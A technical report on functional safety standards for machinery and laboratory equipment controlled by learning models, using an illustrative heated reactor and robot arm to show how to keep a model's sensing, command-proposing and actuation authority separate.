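# Separating sensing, command proposal and actuation authority in automated control of machines and laboratory equipment

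## Feedback loops, safety functions and the three roles

Automated equipment works in a loop: a sensor measures the state of a machine, a controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a command, a motor, heater or valve carries out the command, and the sensor measures again. Such a loop can cause harm, for example by boiling a heated flask dry or crushing a hand with a robot arm. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that deals with the parts that must work correctly to prevent such harm. Its main rules come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in every industry, IEC 62061 adapts it to machinery, and ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls by a somewhat different method.

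Some of these loops now contain a learning model, a component whose behaviour comes from training on data, whether or not it keeps changing afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report on functional safety, gives manufacturing robotics and machine health monitoring as examples of fields where machine learning already works. A model may interpret a camera image, choose a heater setting or drive an arm, and these jobs need quite different precautions.

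### An illustrative rig

One rig carries the calculations throughout. It is invented for illustration, and so are all its figures. A pump feeds a heated bench reactor and a robot arm loads it. At full power the heater adds 0.15 °C per second to the contents. The contents lose heat to a 20 °C room at 0.001 per second times their excess over room temperature. The working limit is 90 °C, and at 120 °C the contents decompose. With T for the temperature and u for the share of full heater power, from 0 to 1, the rate of change in °C per second is:

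dT/dt = 0.15 u − 0.001 (T − 20)

If the heater sticks at full power, the temperature rises until heat loss equals heat gain, so 0.001 (T − 20) = 0.15, which gives T = 170 °C. That is 50 °C above decomposition, without counting any heat that the decomposition releases. Starting from the working limit, the contents reach 120 °C after 1000 × ln(80/50) seconds, or about 470 seconds, so an operator who leaves the room briefly could miss the entire rise.

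### Once round the loop

Suppose the target is 80 °C. Holding it takes 40% of full power, because the loss at that temperature is 0.06 °C per second. If a draught cools the vessel, the probe reads lower, the controller raises the power and the temperature recovers, without anyone having to know about the draught. This self-correction is the reason for building a loop, but it depends on each step getting reliable input from the one before.

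If the probe reads 15 °C low, the controller still works as designed and brings the reading to 80 °C, but the contents are then at 95 °C, above the working limit. The controller has turned a measuring error into a heating error, and the display shows nothing wrong because each new reading is also 15 °C low. The only sign is that the heater runs at 50% of full power instead of 40%, and an operator would have to know the usual figure to notice.

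A computation error behaves differently. If the controller commands too much heat once, an accurate probe shows the rise and the next command can correct it. If the controller keeps commanding too much heat because its program is wrong for this batch, accurate readings do not help. A bad command can also spoil the measurement. If the controller commands too little liquid from the pump, the probe is left in vapour, where it may read low and cause the controller to add more heat.

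The last step, actuation, can fail even when the other two work. If the heater's relay welds shut, the reactor goes from 80 to 120 °C in just under ten minutes, even though the probe correctly reports the rise and the controller correctly commands zero power. In their workshop slides, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, Egawa and Mariani (2022) draw the control system, the equipment and the safety function as three boxes and label the danger "misdirected energy". All the errors above result in misdirected energy, whichever step they start in.

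### Who measures, who proposes, who can move things

The steps of the loop suggest three roles. A component in the **sensing role** produces the measurements or classifications on which a command or a stop depends. A component in the **proposing role** produces a command that another component may accept, alter or reject. A component has **actuation authority** if it can make a motor, heater, valve or pump act without another component's approval.

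The division into three roles is an interpretation of the standards, none of which uses it. They divide a control system into input, logic and output, and they separate ordinary control from safety-related control. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes a safety function as a chain of input device, logic controller and final device. The three roles only partly match these components. For example, a trained classifier that checks camera images for a hand near the arm performs computation, so an engineer might well count it as logic, but it has the sensing role if a stop depends on its output.

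The bigger mismatch is that a model computing a heater setting counts as logic whether its output goes straight to the heater or first through a command gate. A command gate is a component without learned parts that accepts, alters or refuses a proposed command before it reaches the actuator. The two arrangements are very different for safety. If there is a gate, the model only proposes commands, and the gate has authority over the actuator. A model connected directly to the heater has that authority itself, even if the manual calls it "advisory".

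An independent cut-out is a protective device with its own sensor and its own means of removing energy. It does not check commands, so below its trip temperature, a controller wired to the heater keeps full authority over the heater. The cut-out limits only how far a wrong command can take the reactor. Similarly, an interlock allows a hazardous action only while a stated condition holds, such as a door being closed, but leaves the choice of movement to the controller during that time.

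### Safety functions and safe states

The equipment under control is the machine, reactor or instrument that the control system acts on. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft of the definitions in IEC 61508, describes the control system as responding to signals from the process or an operator and making the equipment operate "in the desired manner". The control system includes sensors and final elements. In this report, "ordinary control system" means one that nobody relies on for safety.

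In the 2010 wording that ISO/IEC repeat, a safety function is intended to achieve or maintain a safe state of the equipment "in respect of a specific hazardous event". Cutting the reactor's heater before the contents reach 120 °C is therefore a safety function, but holding the reactor at 80 °C is not, however carefully the controller is tuned. A safety function also needs a complete chain of its own, because even a perfect logic unit cannot protect anyone if its probe has failed. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of ISO 13849-1, allows the safety-related parts to be separate from the machine's control system or an integral part of it, on conditions that belong with the architecture rules.

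The safe state is the condition in which the hazard in question is under control. It can require power to stay on, although people often take it to mean "power off". Turning the power off is safe for overheating in this rig, because the reactor can only cool once the heater is off. Cutting power to the arm, however, might drop an open vessel unless a brake holds the joints. IEC's 1997 draft allows for intermediate safe states before the final one, and for safe states that last only while something continuously controls the equipment. A reaction that made its own heat would need this kind of control, because its cooling pump would have to keep running. Each hazard needs its own safe state, and the safe states for two hazards can conflict.

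How much a safety function must reduce risk depends on how high the risk is without it. IEC's draft therefore first assesses the risk of the equipment and its control system without the protective systems. The 170 °C figure is used in the same way here. One stuck relay is enough to heat the rig past the decomposition temperature, so the rig cannot be left to its ordinary control system.

A smaller heater would be a cheaper remedy. One that added less than 0.10 °C per second could never bring the contents to 120 °C, even if it stuck on, and it could still hold them at 90 °C, which takes 0.07 °C per second. Warming would be slower. At 0.09 °C per second, the reactor would take about 25 minutes to go from room temperature to 90 °C, compared with ten and a half with the large heater. ISO/IEC put this kind of inherently safe design first in their order of risk reduction, guards and protective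 devices second, and information for users third. The illustrative rig keeps its large heater, as many real ones do, so it needs a protective device.

### Random and systematic failure

Egawa and Mariani define a fault as an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job, an error as a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the true one, and a failure as the loss of the ability itself. A corroded contact in the probe is a fault, and the reading of 65 °C when the contents are at 80 °C is an error. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains how IEC 61508 classifies failures by cause, effect and detectability. They are random or systematic, safe or dangerous, and either detected by the system's own diagnostics or hidden until a test or a real emergency reveals them. A cut-out that trips for no reason has failed safely, while one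 whose contacts have welded has failed dangerously, and the failure may go unnoticed.

The division of failures by cause matters most for learning models. Random hardware failures come from wear and other degradation. A manufacturer who has observed thousands of relays can predict their failure rate, but not when a given relay will fail. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the specification, the design or the software, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures removes it. According to IEC's 1997 draft, repair without modification usually leaves the cause in place, simulating the cause can reproduce the failure, and engineers usually cannot quantify safety against systematic failures.

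Most errors of a learning model are systematic. For example, a model that judges the liquid level from a camera and has only seen clear liquids might report a full vessel when a foaming batch arrives, although the vessel is half empty. Replacing the camera and computer does not correct the error, and it will recur with the next foaming batch. A second copy of the model, installed as a check, makes the same mistake at the same time. This is a common cause failure, in which one fault or event disables two parts assumed to be independent. In the notation of the 1997 draft, the failures A and B are dependent when P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). For two copies of one model looking at the same picture, the left side may be close to P(A) alone, so the second copy adds almost no protection.

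ISO/IEC trace the problem to how developers build trained models, which is largely from data rather than from a specification as with ordinary software. If the data miss an important case, the model is wrong there. Adding more data from common conditions can make this worse by steering the model away from rare but real ones. Successful runs of the reactor will supply thousands of readings near 80 °C but hardly any near 115 °C, where a safety function would need the model to be right. In complex models such as neural networks, engineers often cannot find the gap by inspecting the parameters.

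These errors are systematic even when a model chooses among possible outputs by chance. The same input can then give different results, but the cause still lies in the model's design and training, not in a worn part. Developers do measure error rates on test data, but such a rate can be used like a relay's random failure rate only while the inputs in service resemble those in the test. A new reagent or a new lamp above the bench can suddenly change the rate. The computer running the model does have random failures, which the established methods handle.

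### Grades of reliability

Standards grade a safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously. ISO 13849-1 uses five Performance Levels (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). IEC 61508 uses four Safety Integrity Levels (SIL), with 4 the highest, and IEC 62061 uses the same scale. In the table below, the hourly bands for PL a to e come from Lundteigen, and the SIL 4 figures come from Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*. The rest of the last column follows the IEC 61508 bands, which widen tenfold with each step down in SIL.

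| PL | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand (SIL only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| none | 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

PL d and SIL 2 thus cover the same range, 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a thousand such safety functions in continuous service can be expected to have roughly one to nine dangerous failures a year. Older texts call this measure a probability. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 calls it an average frequency, but DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that the new name brings no technical change. To qualify for a PL or SIL, a safety function must also meet requirements on its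 architecture and development process, partly because the failure-rate calculation does not cover systematic failures.

The last column of the table is for safety functions that seldom have to act. A device that may wait for years is graded by the chance that it is broken when it is needed. IEC's 1997 draft sets the limit of this low demand mode at one demand a year, where a demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act, and adds a condition tied to how often someone tests the device. An interlock on a door that people open ten times a day is far above that limit, so its grade comes from the hourly column. A cut-out against overheating may well fall within it. ISO 13849-1 excludes low demand mode, so a builder who has graded the whole robot cell in Performance Levels needs IEC 61508 for such a cut-out.

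A learning model can change the demand rate on a safety function without altering the function itself. For example, a cut-out might have a probability of failure on demand of 0.005, inside the SIL 2 band. If the ordinary controller lets the reactor run hot once in ten years, the cut-out fails to stop an overheating about once in 2,000 years. If the controller is replaced with a model that lets the reactor run hot once a year, the cut-out fails to stop an overheating about once in 200 years, even though the cut-out and its certificate are unchanged. ISO/IEC use a higher or lower demand rate as their example of how AI outside a safety function can still affect it indirectly.

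The definitions are being revised slightly. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a committee draft for the third edition, lists low, high and continuous demand as separate modes and adds terms for classes of AI software. The second edition, from 2010, is still the published version, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third.

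A builder or assessor first finds the rules that apply to the factory or laboratory equipment, then decides which of the three roles the learning model actually holds and considers the requirements of that role. Next, they test that the separation works. They then have the harder job of maintaining it when someone changes the model, the wiring or the chemistry.

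## What machinery standards keep apart

A heated reactor with a robot arm is a machine, so its builder starts with machinery standards. Besides IEC 61508, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, these include ISO 10218 for industrial robots and IEC 60204-1 for the electrical equipment of machines, including ways of stopping them.

### Ordinary control and safety-related systems

IEC 61508 distinguishes safety-related systems from ordinary control, which covers the rest of the control system. A safety-related system consists of all the hardware, software and people needed to carry out a safety function, according to the IEC explanation in Omron's *What Is A Safety-Related System In The Context Of IEC 61508?* It can stand alone, like a fire detection system, or be part of other equipment, like the speed control of a machine tool's motor.

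Ordinary control is much cheaper to build because it does not have to meet a SIL, but the builder must meet several conditions to treat a controller as ordinary. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* reproduces a 2005 IEC text that summarises them. The builder must assume that the controller has more than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and show that it achieves the assumed rate. They must also identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and keep it separate and independent from all safety-related systems. A controller that misses any of these conditions counts as safety-related.

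SIL 1 begins at a rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 11 years. Nobody may claim a lower rate for an ordinary controller, however well it has performed, unless they build it as a safety-related system.

The illustrative rig shows why this limit is useful. Suppose its builder claims that the controller lets the reactor run hot only once in 100 years. A cut-out whose probability of failure on demand is 0.04, which is in the SIL 1 band, would then appear to keep overheating to once in 2,500 years. If the controller really lets the reactor run hot once in ten years, the true figure is once in 250 years. The limit rules out the 100-year claim, so the builder has to buy a better cut-out.

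IEC 61511, the process industry standard, provides a second way to give credit to ordinary control. It lets a planner count an ordinary control loop as a layer of protection, but for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. IEC TS 63394, a 2023 specification that gives guidance on the two machine control standards, leaves out this kind of credit.

A learning model can sit in the ordinary controller under these rules, but two of the conditions become harder to meet. The model's tested error rate may not hold in service, so a cautious builder would assume a high rate, such as one dangerous failure a year, and choose the cut-out accordingly. The builder also has no practical way to list everything that could go wrong inside a neural network, but can list what its output could do. The heater command can only lie between 0 and 1, and the worst case is full power for long enough that the reactor's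 contents decompose.

A single shared part can defeat independence. Suppose the cut-out is set to trip at 105 °C but takes its reading from the controller's probe. If that probe reads 15 °C low, the controller overheats the contents, and the cut-out doesn't trip until they reach 120 °C, their decomposition temperature. Part 5 of IEC 61508, which gives guidance on choosing SILs, illustrates common cause failures of this type between ordinary control and the safety-related system.

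Some sharing is unavoidable. For example, the motor drive that moves the arm also has to stop it. IEC 61508 treats a shared component as entirely safety-related unless the designer can show that a failure of the ordinary part cannot cause a dangerous failure of the safety part. Running a learning model on the processor that handles the safety logic would therefore bring the model under the safety requirements too, which would cost far more than giving the model its own computer.

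### Input, logic and output in ISO 13849-1

According to BSI (2023), the safety-related parts covered by ISO 13849-1 run from safety-related inputs to safety-related outputs. IEC, quoting the 2015 edition, says they start at the component where the signal originates, such as the cam and roller of a position switch, and end at the power control elements, such as the main contacts of a contactor, so they do not include the motor.

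The whole chain has to reach the required Performance Level. Suppose an interlock on the door of the rig's enclosure stops the arm. Its position switch has 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, its safety relay 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the cut-off in the arm's drive 5 × 10⁻⁷. Each is within PL d, but together they have 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is only PL c. If the builder fits a switch with 10⁻⁷ instead, the total falls to 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is within PL d.

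The failure rate is only part of the grade. ISO 13849-1 also sorts structures into five Categories by how they behave when something breaks.

| Category | Structure | Effect of a single fault | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel, with components suited to the expected conditions | Can disable the safety function unnoticed | b |
| 1 | One channel, with well-tried components and principles | Can still disable it, but is less likely to occur | c |
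| 2 | One channel with an automatic test at intervals | Can disable it until the next test, which reveals the loss | d |
| 3 | Usually two channels, with some monitoring | Cannot disable it alone, but several undetected faults together can | d, or e with very reliable components |
| 4 | Usually two channels, with thorough monitoring | Cannot disable it, and either the system detects the fault by the next demand or further faults do no harm | e |

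Depending on the Category, the designer must also show certain metrics. NewTec, a consultancy, lists these as mean time to dangerous failure, diagnostic coverage (how reliably the system detects its own dangerous faults) and resistance to common cause failure. It adds that the 2023 edition has a chapter on software safety requirements.

The Categories are little help with a learning model. Under ISO 13849-1, complex electronics such as microprocessors do not count as "well-tried", so a single computer that runs a model without any test or second channel could be Category B at best. Adding a second computer would give the two-channel structure of Category 3, which tolerates the failure of one computer but not an error shared by two copies of the same model.

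### IEC 62061 as the alternative

A builder may instead of ISO 13849-1 use IEC 62061, which grades safety functions no higher than SIL 3. IEC 62061 uses hardware fault tolerance where ISO 13849-1 uses Categories. A tolerance of N means that N + 1 faults could cause the loss of the safety function. A tolerance of 1 resembles Category 3 in that one fault alone does not cause this loss. IEC 62061 limits the SIL of a subsystem according to its fault tolerance and the share of its failures that are either not dangerous or detected by its diagnostics.

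The two standards now overlap a good deal. Both cover hydraulic and pneumatic parts as well as electrical ones, and according to IEC, the 2021 edition of IEC 62061 contains information for translating between SILs and the Categories and PLs of ISO 13849-1. IEC (2024) has since amended that edition. For most robot cells, the choice between the two standards probably depends on which data the component suppliers provide.

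A difference in scope matters more for learning models. IEC 62061 (IEC, 2021) excludes the design of complex programmable electronic subsystems, such as systems on a chip and microcontroller boards, and refers designers to IEC 61508. A builder can use IEC 62061 to fit a certified safety controller into a machine, but anyone developing a safety subsystem around a neural network would need IEC 61508.

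Like ISO 13849-1, TS 63394 excludes low demand mode, but it defines a "rarely activated safety function", which the designer builds for at least one demand a year even though some years pass without any. A builder who pessimistically expects the learning model to overheat the reactor once a year could therefore keep the reactor's cut-out within the machine standards. If they expect one demand in ten years, they still need IEC 61508.

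### A required Performance Level for the robot arm

ISO 13849-1 provides a risk graph for deciding which PL a safety function needs. The designer imagines the machine without the safety function and judges whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether people would be exposed rarely or often, and whether they could avoid the harm. A slight injury starts at PL a and a serious one at PL c. Frequent exposure raises the PL by one grade, as does harm that people can hardly avoid.

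On the rig, the arm could crush an operator's hand against the reactor. The injury could be permanent, so the requirement starts at PL c. The operator reaches in to change samples six times an hour, and ISO 13849-1 advises counting anything more than once every 15 minutes as frequent, which raises the requirement to PL d. The requirement also depends on whether the operator can avoid the arm. If the arm follows a fixed path at 0.25 metres per second in plain view, the operator can see it coming and pull back, so the requirement stays at PL d.

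If a learning model chooses the path and allows speeds of 1 metre per second, the operator can no longer predict the movement and can hardly avoid harm, so the same door interlock needs PL e. The model therefore raises the requirement on a safety function even though it is not part of that function. A fixed speed limit outside the model could bring the requirement back to PL d if the movements also remain easy to follow, but the limit would then be a safety function itself and would need its own PL.

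The 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1 also let designers lower the required performance level by one step if they could justify a low probability of the hazardous event. A learning model is a poor basis for that justification, for the same reason that its failure rate is hard to prove.

For robots, the graph's result is not always final. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d with a Category 3 structure by default. In the 2025 edition, ISO's *Robotics*, Part 2 has a mandatory annex with performance requirements for safety functions, which IDEC, a maker of safety switches, lists among the additions. The builder has to check the graph's result against that annex and should also consider how often the safeguard will interrupt the work. Drives and Controls warns that people have more incentive to tamper with safety devices if the designer neglects productivity.

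### Who may command the arm

ISO 10218 has two parts. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine, in the words of the summary accompanying ISO's *Robotics*, and Part 2 covers the finished application or cell. In February 2025, Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reported the first major revision since 2011. Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* points out that national adoptions follow under their own names and timetables. The US edition is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which Mattalian (2026) lists among her topics in *Q&A*.

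Single point of control is the most important rule for a learning model. In the 2011 edition, once a person controls the robot from the handheld pendant, no other source may start its motion or change who is in control. This is meant to protect someone standing next to the arm from a command sent by a person or system that cannot see them. The 2025 edition of Part 2 has one clause on single point of control and another on local and remote control, and IDEC counts the cell requirements on this subject as new. A specification for a new cell should quote the 2025 wording, since the 2011 wording gives only the principle.

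Under this principle, a learning model is a remote source whether it runs on a server or on a computer in the next room, so local control takes precedence over it. On the rig, the arm's controller must therefore ignore the model's commands as soon as the operator takes the pendant. Instructing the model not to send commands in manual mode would not be enough, because the rule would then depend on the component it is meant to exclude.

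Part 1 of the 2025 edition calls for a mode selector. ANSI describe a selector that is lockable in each position, for instance with a key, and allows only one control or operating mode per position. Other means, such as access codes, may replace the selector. A physical key is the better choice where software agents have accounts on the cell's network, since an agent with the code could switch the cell to automatic while the operator's hands are inside. The scope of IEC 61508 also requires the hazard analysis to consider malicious and unauthorised actions, so the analysis should include an intruder who takes over the model's computer.

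Under IEC 60204-1, a stop function overrides the related start functions, so a model's start commands have no effect while a stop is active, however often it sends them. Closing the door again must not set the arm moving. Someone must first reset the safety function, and the reset only permits a start, which needs a separate command. If the model's last command is still queued then, the controller should discard it because the scene may have changed.

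### Stop categories and safe torque off

IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which are unrelated to the Categories of ISO 13849-1. In a category 0 stop, the machine's actuators lose power immediately. In category 1, the actuators stay powered until they have brought the machine to a controlled halt, then lose power. In category 2, they also bring the machine to a controlled halt but stay powered afterwards. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

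If the rig's arm is carrying an open vessel, a category 0 stop may spill the contents because the brakes grip wherever the arm is. A category 1 stop is gentler, but it relies on whatever controls the motors to slow the arm. Suppose the drive removes power 0.5 seconds after the stop signal, whether or not the arm has slowed. If the controller fails to brake, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels up to half a metre before it loses power, which is far enough to reach someone's hand. The builder can shorten the delay or have the drive monitor the deceleration and cut the power early.

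This affects what a learning model may control. If the model computes the motor commands directly, it also controls braking unless the drive takes over the deceleration. Letting the drive take over is better, because the builder then needs to trust only the drive for the stop and can let the model plan ordinary movements.

Safe torque off is the usual way of removing power from a motor. This drive function, defined in IEC 61800-5-2, prevents the drive from supplying the energy the motor needs to produce torque. The controller can still send commands, but they have no effect, so safe torque off removes the controller's actuation authority without relying on the controller. Used alone, it produces a category 0 stop, and at the end of a controlled halt it completes a category 1 stop.

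It has two limits that builders sometimes overlook. It does not brake, so the arm still depends on the brakes in its joints. It also does not isolate the drive from the mains, so a technician who opens the cabinet can still touch live parts. The reactor's heater needs a different device for the same purpose, such as a contactor that only the cut-out controls.

### What these standards state about machine learning

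ISO's main statement on machine learning in machinery is ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 technical report. It shows, mostly through examples, how to include a learning application in the ordinary risk assessment for machines. One example is a laser cutter that removes finished parts from a metal sheet with suction cups and pins. If the first attempt fails, the machine tries another way, and a central process analyses the data and passes the improved method to all machines of the same type. ISO sees no need for extra safety measures here, because guards already keep people away from the cutting table.

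The cutter's behaviour changes after its sale, and ISO accept this because the guard works whatever the machine does behind it. People may be anywhere in the path of a vehicle that chooses its own route through a factory, however, and ISO list higher speed, stronger acceleration and sudden changes of direction as additional risks. Their remedies are sensors that detect people and slow or stop the vehicle, and a speed limit so that contact does no harm.

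ISO/TR 22100-5 concludes that the ordinary method of risk assessment can "completely" address the risks of AI in machinery, but its scope excludes the hardest cases: machines designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, and AI in safety systems, such as safety-related sensors. ISO/IEC acknowledged in 2024 that little information existed on how to specify, design and verify functionally safe AI systems. The report also relies on "predetermined boundaries" without stating which component must enforce them. A speed limit that exists only in a model's training is not a useful boundary, because nothing enforces it in a new situation.

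The guard argument works for the rig's arm if the enclosure is closed and the door interlock has the required PL. It does not work for the reactor, because a guard that keeps hands out will not stop the contents from decomposing. A model that controls the heater therefore needs the cut-out even when the room is empty.

ISO 10218-2:2025 does not mention machine learning in its scope or clause headings. Its rules on modes, stops and single point of control apply to a robot controlled by a learning model as they do to any other robot, but it sets no separate test for the model. ISO does not count laboratory automation as medical use, so the standard's exclusion of medical robots does not apply to laboratory robots. But the standard does exclude the hazards of explosive atmospheres and of inherently dangerous loads such as acids, so it covers a robot arm hitting a person but not the harm done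 by acid the arm spills.

### Permissions on the rig

The table applies these rules to the rig in the recommended arrangement, which has a command gate between the model and the actuators. The table is an interpretation, since none of the standards contains one like it. "Act" means actuation authority.

| Component | Read | Propose | Act | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning model | Ordinary probes and cameras, and copies of safety signals | Yes, in automatic mode | No | May request a stop, but no safety function relies on it |
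| Ordinary controller with command gate | Ordinary probes, the model's commands and the mode selector | Not needed | Yes, while the mode and the safety functions allow it | Normal stops, without safety credit |
| Operator with pendant | The arm, directly and on the display | Not needed | Yes, as the only source of motion in manual mode | Yes, at any time |
| Door interlock and safety logic | Their own switches | No | No, they only permit motion | Yes, through safe torque off, at the required PL |
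| Independent cut-out | Its own temperature probe | No | No | Yes, for the heater |
| Emergency stop | The operator's button | No | No | Yes, category 0 or 1, overriding every start |

Copies of safety signals should travel only from the safety system to the model. The model may read that the door is open and plan around it, but if it can also write to the same network address, it could mark the door as closed. If the builder removes the gate and connects the model directly to the drives, the first row of the table changes from "No" to "Yes" under "Act", and the interlock and cut-out then have to handle any command the hardware can carry out.

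## What laboratory equipment standards keep apart

Most laboratory instruments come under IEC 61010, a series on the safety of electrical equipment. Its general part, IEC 61010-1, *Safety requirements for electrical equipment for measurement, control, and laboratory use* (2010), covers test and measurement equipment, industrial process-control equipment and laboratory equipment. It addresses hazards one at a time: electric shock, moving parts, fire, heat, fluids, radiation and escaping gases. It gives much less guidance than the machinery standards on how a builder should divide up a control system.

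### What the instrument parts cover

Two of the more specialised parts matter for the illustrative rig. Part 2-010, which the Estonian standards body EVS (2020) has adopted, applies to any equipment that has heating materials as one of its functions. The 2019 IEC edition of Part 2-081 applies to automatic and semi-automatic laboratory equipment. Such equipment, which includes analysers and pipetting machines, measures or modifies samples and carries out all or part of the process without manual intervention. Part 2-081 also covers equipment that forms part of such a system. Diagnostic equipment for medical samples has its own part.

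The series protects people from the instrument. Part 2-081 adds biohazards and hazardous chemicals to the scope, but mostly requires labels and instructions for them. Where safety requires it, the manufacturer must mark each gas or liquid connector with the substance, the maximum pressure and the direction of flow. The instructions must list any poisonous gases the equipment can release and the possible quantities. Operators can act on this information, but it does not stop a command that arrives over the network.

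The fault tests have a similar limit, because the manufacturer can only test for the materials and uses it expects. For heating equipment, the tester disables the temperature controller, leaves the heater on and checks that nobody would get a shock or burn and that no fire would spread. The rig's reactor would climb to 170 °C in this test. If the manufacturer ran it with silicone oil, the reactor might pass, even though the batch the laboratory later puts in it decomposes at 120 °C.

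### Interlocks with electronic or programmable parts

Clause 15 of IEC 61010-1 requires an interlock that protects an operator to remove the hazard before the operator can reach it. A single fault in the interlock must either be unlikely during the equipment's life or be unable to cause a hazard. This requirement suits a lid switch, which a test laboratory can open and close thousands of times. It is less useful for an interlock that runs a program, because repeated cycling may never reveal a programming mistake.

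The 2015 edition of IEC's Part 2-081 added a requirement for interlock systems with electronic or programmable components. Under the 2019 wording, designers "can" determine the reliability and design requirements by applying IEC 62061, ISO 13849 or another solution with equivalent functional safety. The 2019 list of technical changes does not mention this clause, so the wording probably dates from 2015.

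The IEC announced this as a requirement but presents it as an alternative method. A manufacturer can therefore comply without stating a PL or SIL for a programmable interlock. Two centrifuges may both meet Part 2-081 even if only one has a lid lock with a known PL. A builder who wants to rely on the lock when a robot arm loads the centrifuge has to ask the manufacturer for the lock's PL or SIL, and treat the lock as ordinary control if it has neither.

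The draft of IEC's *Amendment 2* (2025) would clarify how IEC 61010-1 treats software. Software in a safety function would count as protection during fault tests only if it meets Clause 15. Otherwise the tester disables the software function, and the equipment has to pass without it. If a manufacturer used a learning model to detect an overheating vessel and could not show that the model met Clause 15, the equipment would have to pass with the model switched off.

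The draft also leaves some gaps that matter for a learning model:

- Testers apply faults one at a time, together with any further faults that the first one causes. They do not combine a failed probe with an unrelated bad command.
- Cybersecurity is outside the scope, so the tests do not consider an intruder who sends commands.
- The draft defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use the supplier did not intend but which may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A model's odd choice of commands is not human behaviour, and it may not be predictable either.

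A careful manufacturer would include model-generated commands in its risk assessment, because Clause 17 of IEC 61010-1 addresses hazards that the other clauses do not cover.

IEC registered the final draft of the amendment in February 2026. SIQ's *IEC 61010-1 Amendment 2* (2025), a note from a Slovenian test body, says that no further technical changes are expected after this stage. The catalogue entry for the European version lists a publication date of March 2027. Until the amendment is in force, buyers should ask manufacturers how they treated software in the fault tests.

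### Hazards that belong to no single instrument

Suppose the rig has a dispenser with hydrochloric acid in one line and bleach in another. A command to dispense 10 ml from either line is valid, but if both portions go into the same open vessel, they release chlorine. With excess acid, and bleach that contains 0.7 moles of hypochlorite per litre, the mixture can give off about 0.17 litres of chlorine gas. Spread through an enclosure of one cubic metre, that is 170 parts per million. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health classes 10 parts per million as immediately dangerous to life or health.

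Nothing in the dispenser has failed, so a single-fault test would not reveal the problem. A manufacturer could foresee the mixture if the dispenser were built for one fixed chemical procedure, but cannot know what each laboratory will connect to a general-purpose dispenser. Both commands would also pass a range check, because both volumes are normal. The laboratory has to either keep the two liquids on lines that cannot reach the same vessel or check each command against a record of what the vessel already contains.

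Joining instruments also creates hazards. If the cut-out shuts off the rig's heater, the feed pump may keep running because it came from another manufacturer and isn't connected to the cut-out. At 20 ml per minute, the pump would fill 300 ml of free space in 15 minutes, and the reactor would then overflow. This can happen even if both manufacturers fully met IEC 61010, so whoever joins the instruments has to decide, for each hazard, which instruments must stop together.

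Part 2-081 also excludes the handling of material outside the equipment, so, like ISO 10218-2, it does not cover acid spills involving the robot arm.

Part 2-120, from IEC (2016), covered the machinery aspects of laboratory, measuring and control equipment, including assemblies "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole". Its contents list includes clauses on safety-related control systems and maintenance. IEC withdrew it on 30 April 2020, and the European version has also been withdrawn. None of the current special parts listed in the draft Amendment 2 is about machinery. Builders therefore have to use the machinery standards for the arm, and they still need their own analysis for the chemistry.

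### Command interfaces: SiLA 2 and LADS

An automated laboratory needs a common way for software to communicate with instruments from different manufacturers. Two open standards provide one, and both include locks and permissions that a builder could mistake for safety devices.

SiLA 2 comes from the consortium Standardization in Lab Automation. Each instrument is a server, and the software that uses it, such as a scheduler or a learning model, is a client. The server offers "features", which are groups of commands and properties that the manufacturer describes in a machine-readable file. A reactor might have a temperature feature with the current temperature as a property and a command to heat to a given target.

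The Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS) extends OPC UA, an industrial communication standard. The OPC Foundation developed LADS with SPECTARIS, a German industry association. OPC UA presents a device as a tree of variables and methods, and LADS specifies the layout of that tree for laboratory devices. A device contains functional units, which contain functions such as a temperature sensor, a heater control or a lid.

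| Item | SiLA 2 | LADS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | A property that a client reads once or, if the server allows it, subscribes to | The value of a sensor function, which a client can read or subscribe to |
| Set-point | Usually a parameter of a command, which can have a permitted range | The target value of a control function, kept apart from its current value |
| Exclusive use | A client locks the server with an identifier and sends that identifier with later requests | A client takes a lock on the device or unit, and the server refuses changes from others |
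| Permission | The client logs in, receives an access token and sends it with protected requests | The server assigns roles to users and gives each role rights to read, write or call methods |

Because readings and set-points are separate items, a builder can let a learning model read the temperature but not change the target, which helps keep the model in the sensing role during normal operation. If the model may also write the target, it has actuation authority unless a command gate can refuse the new value.

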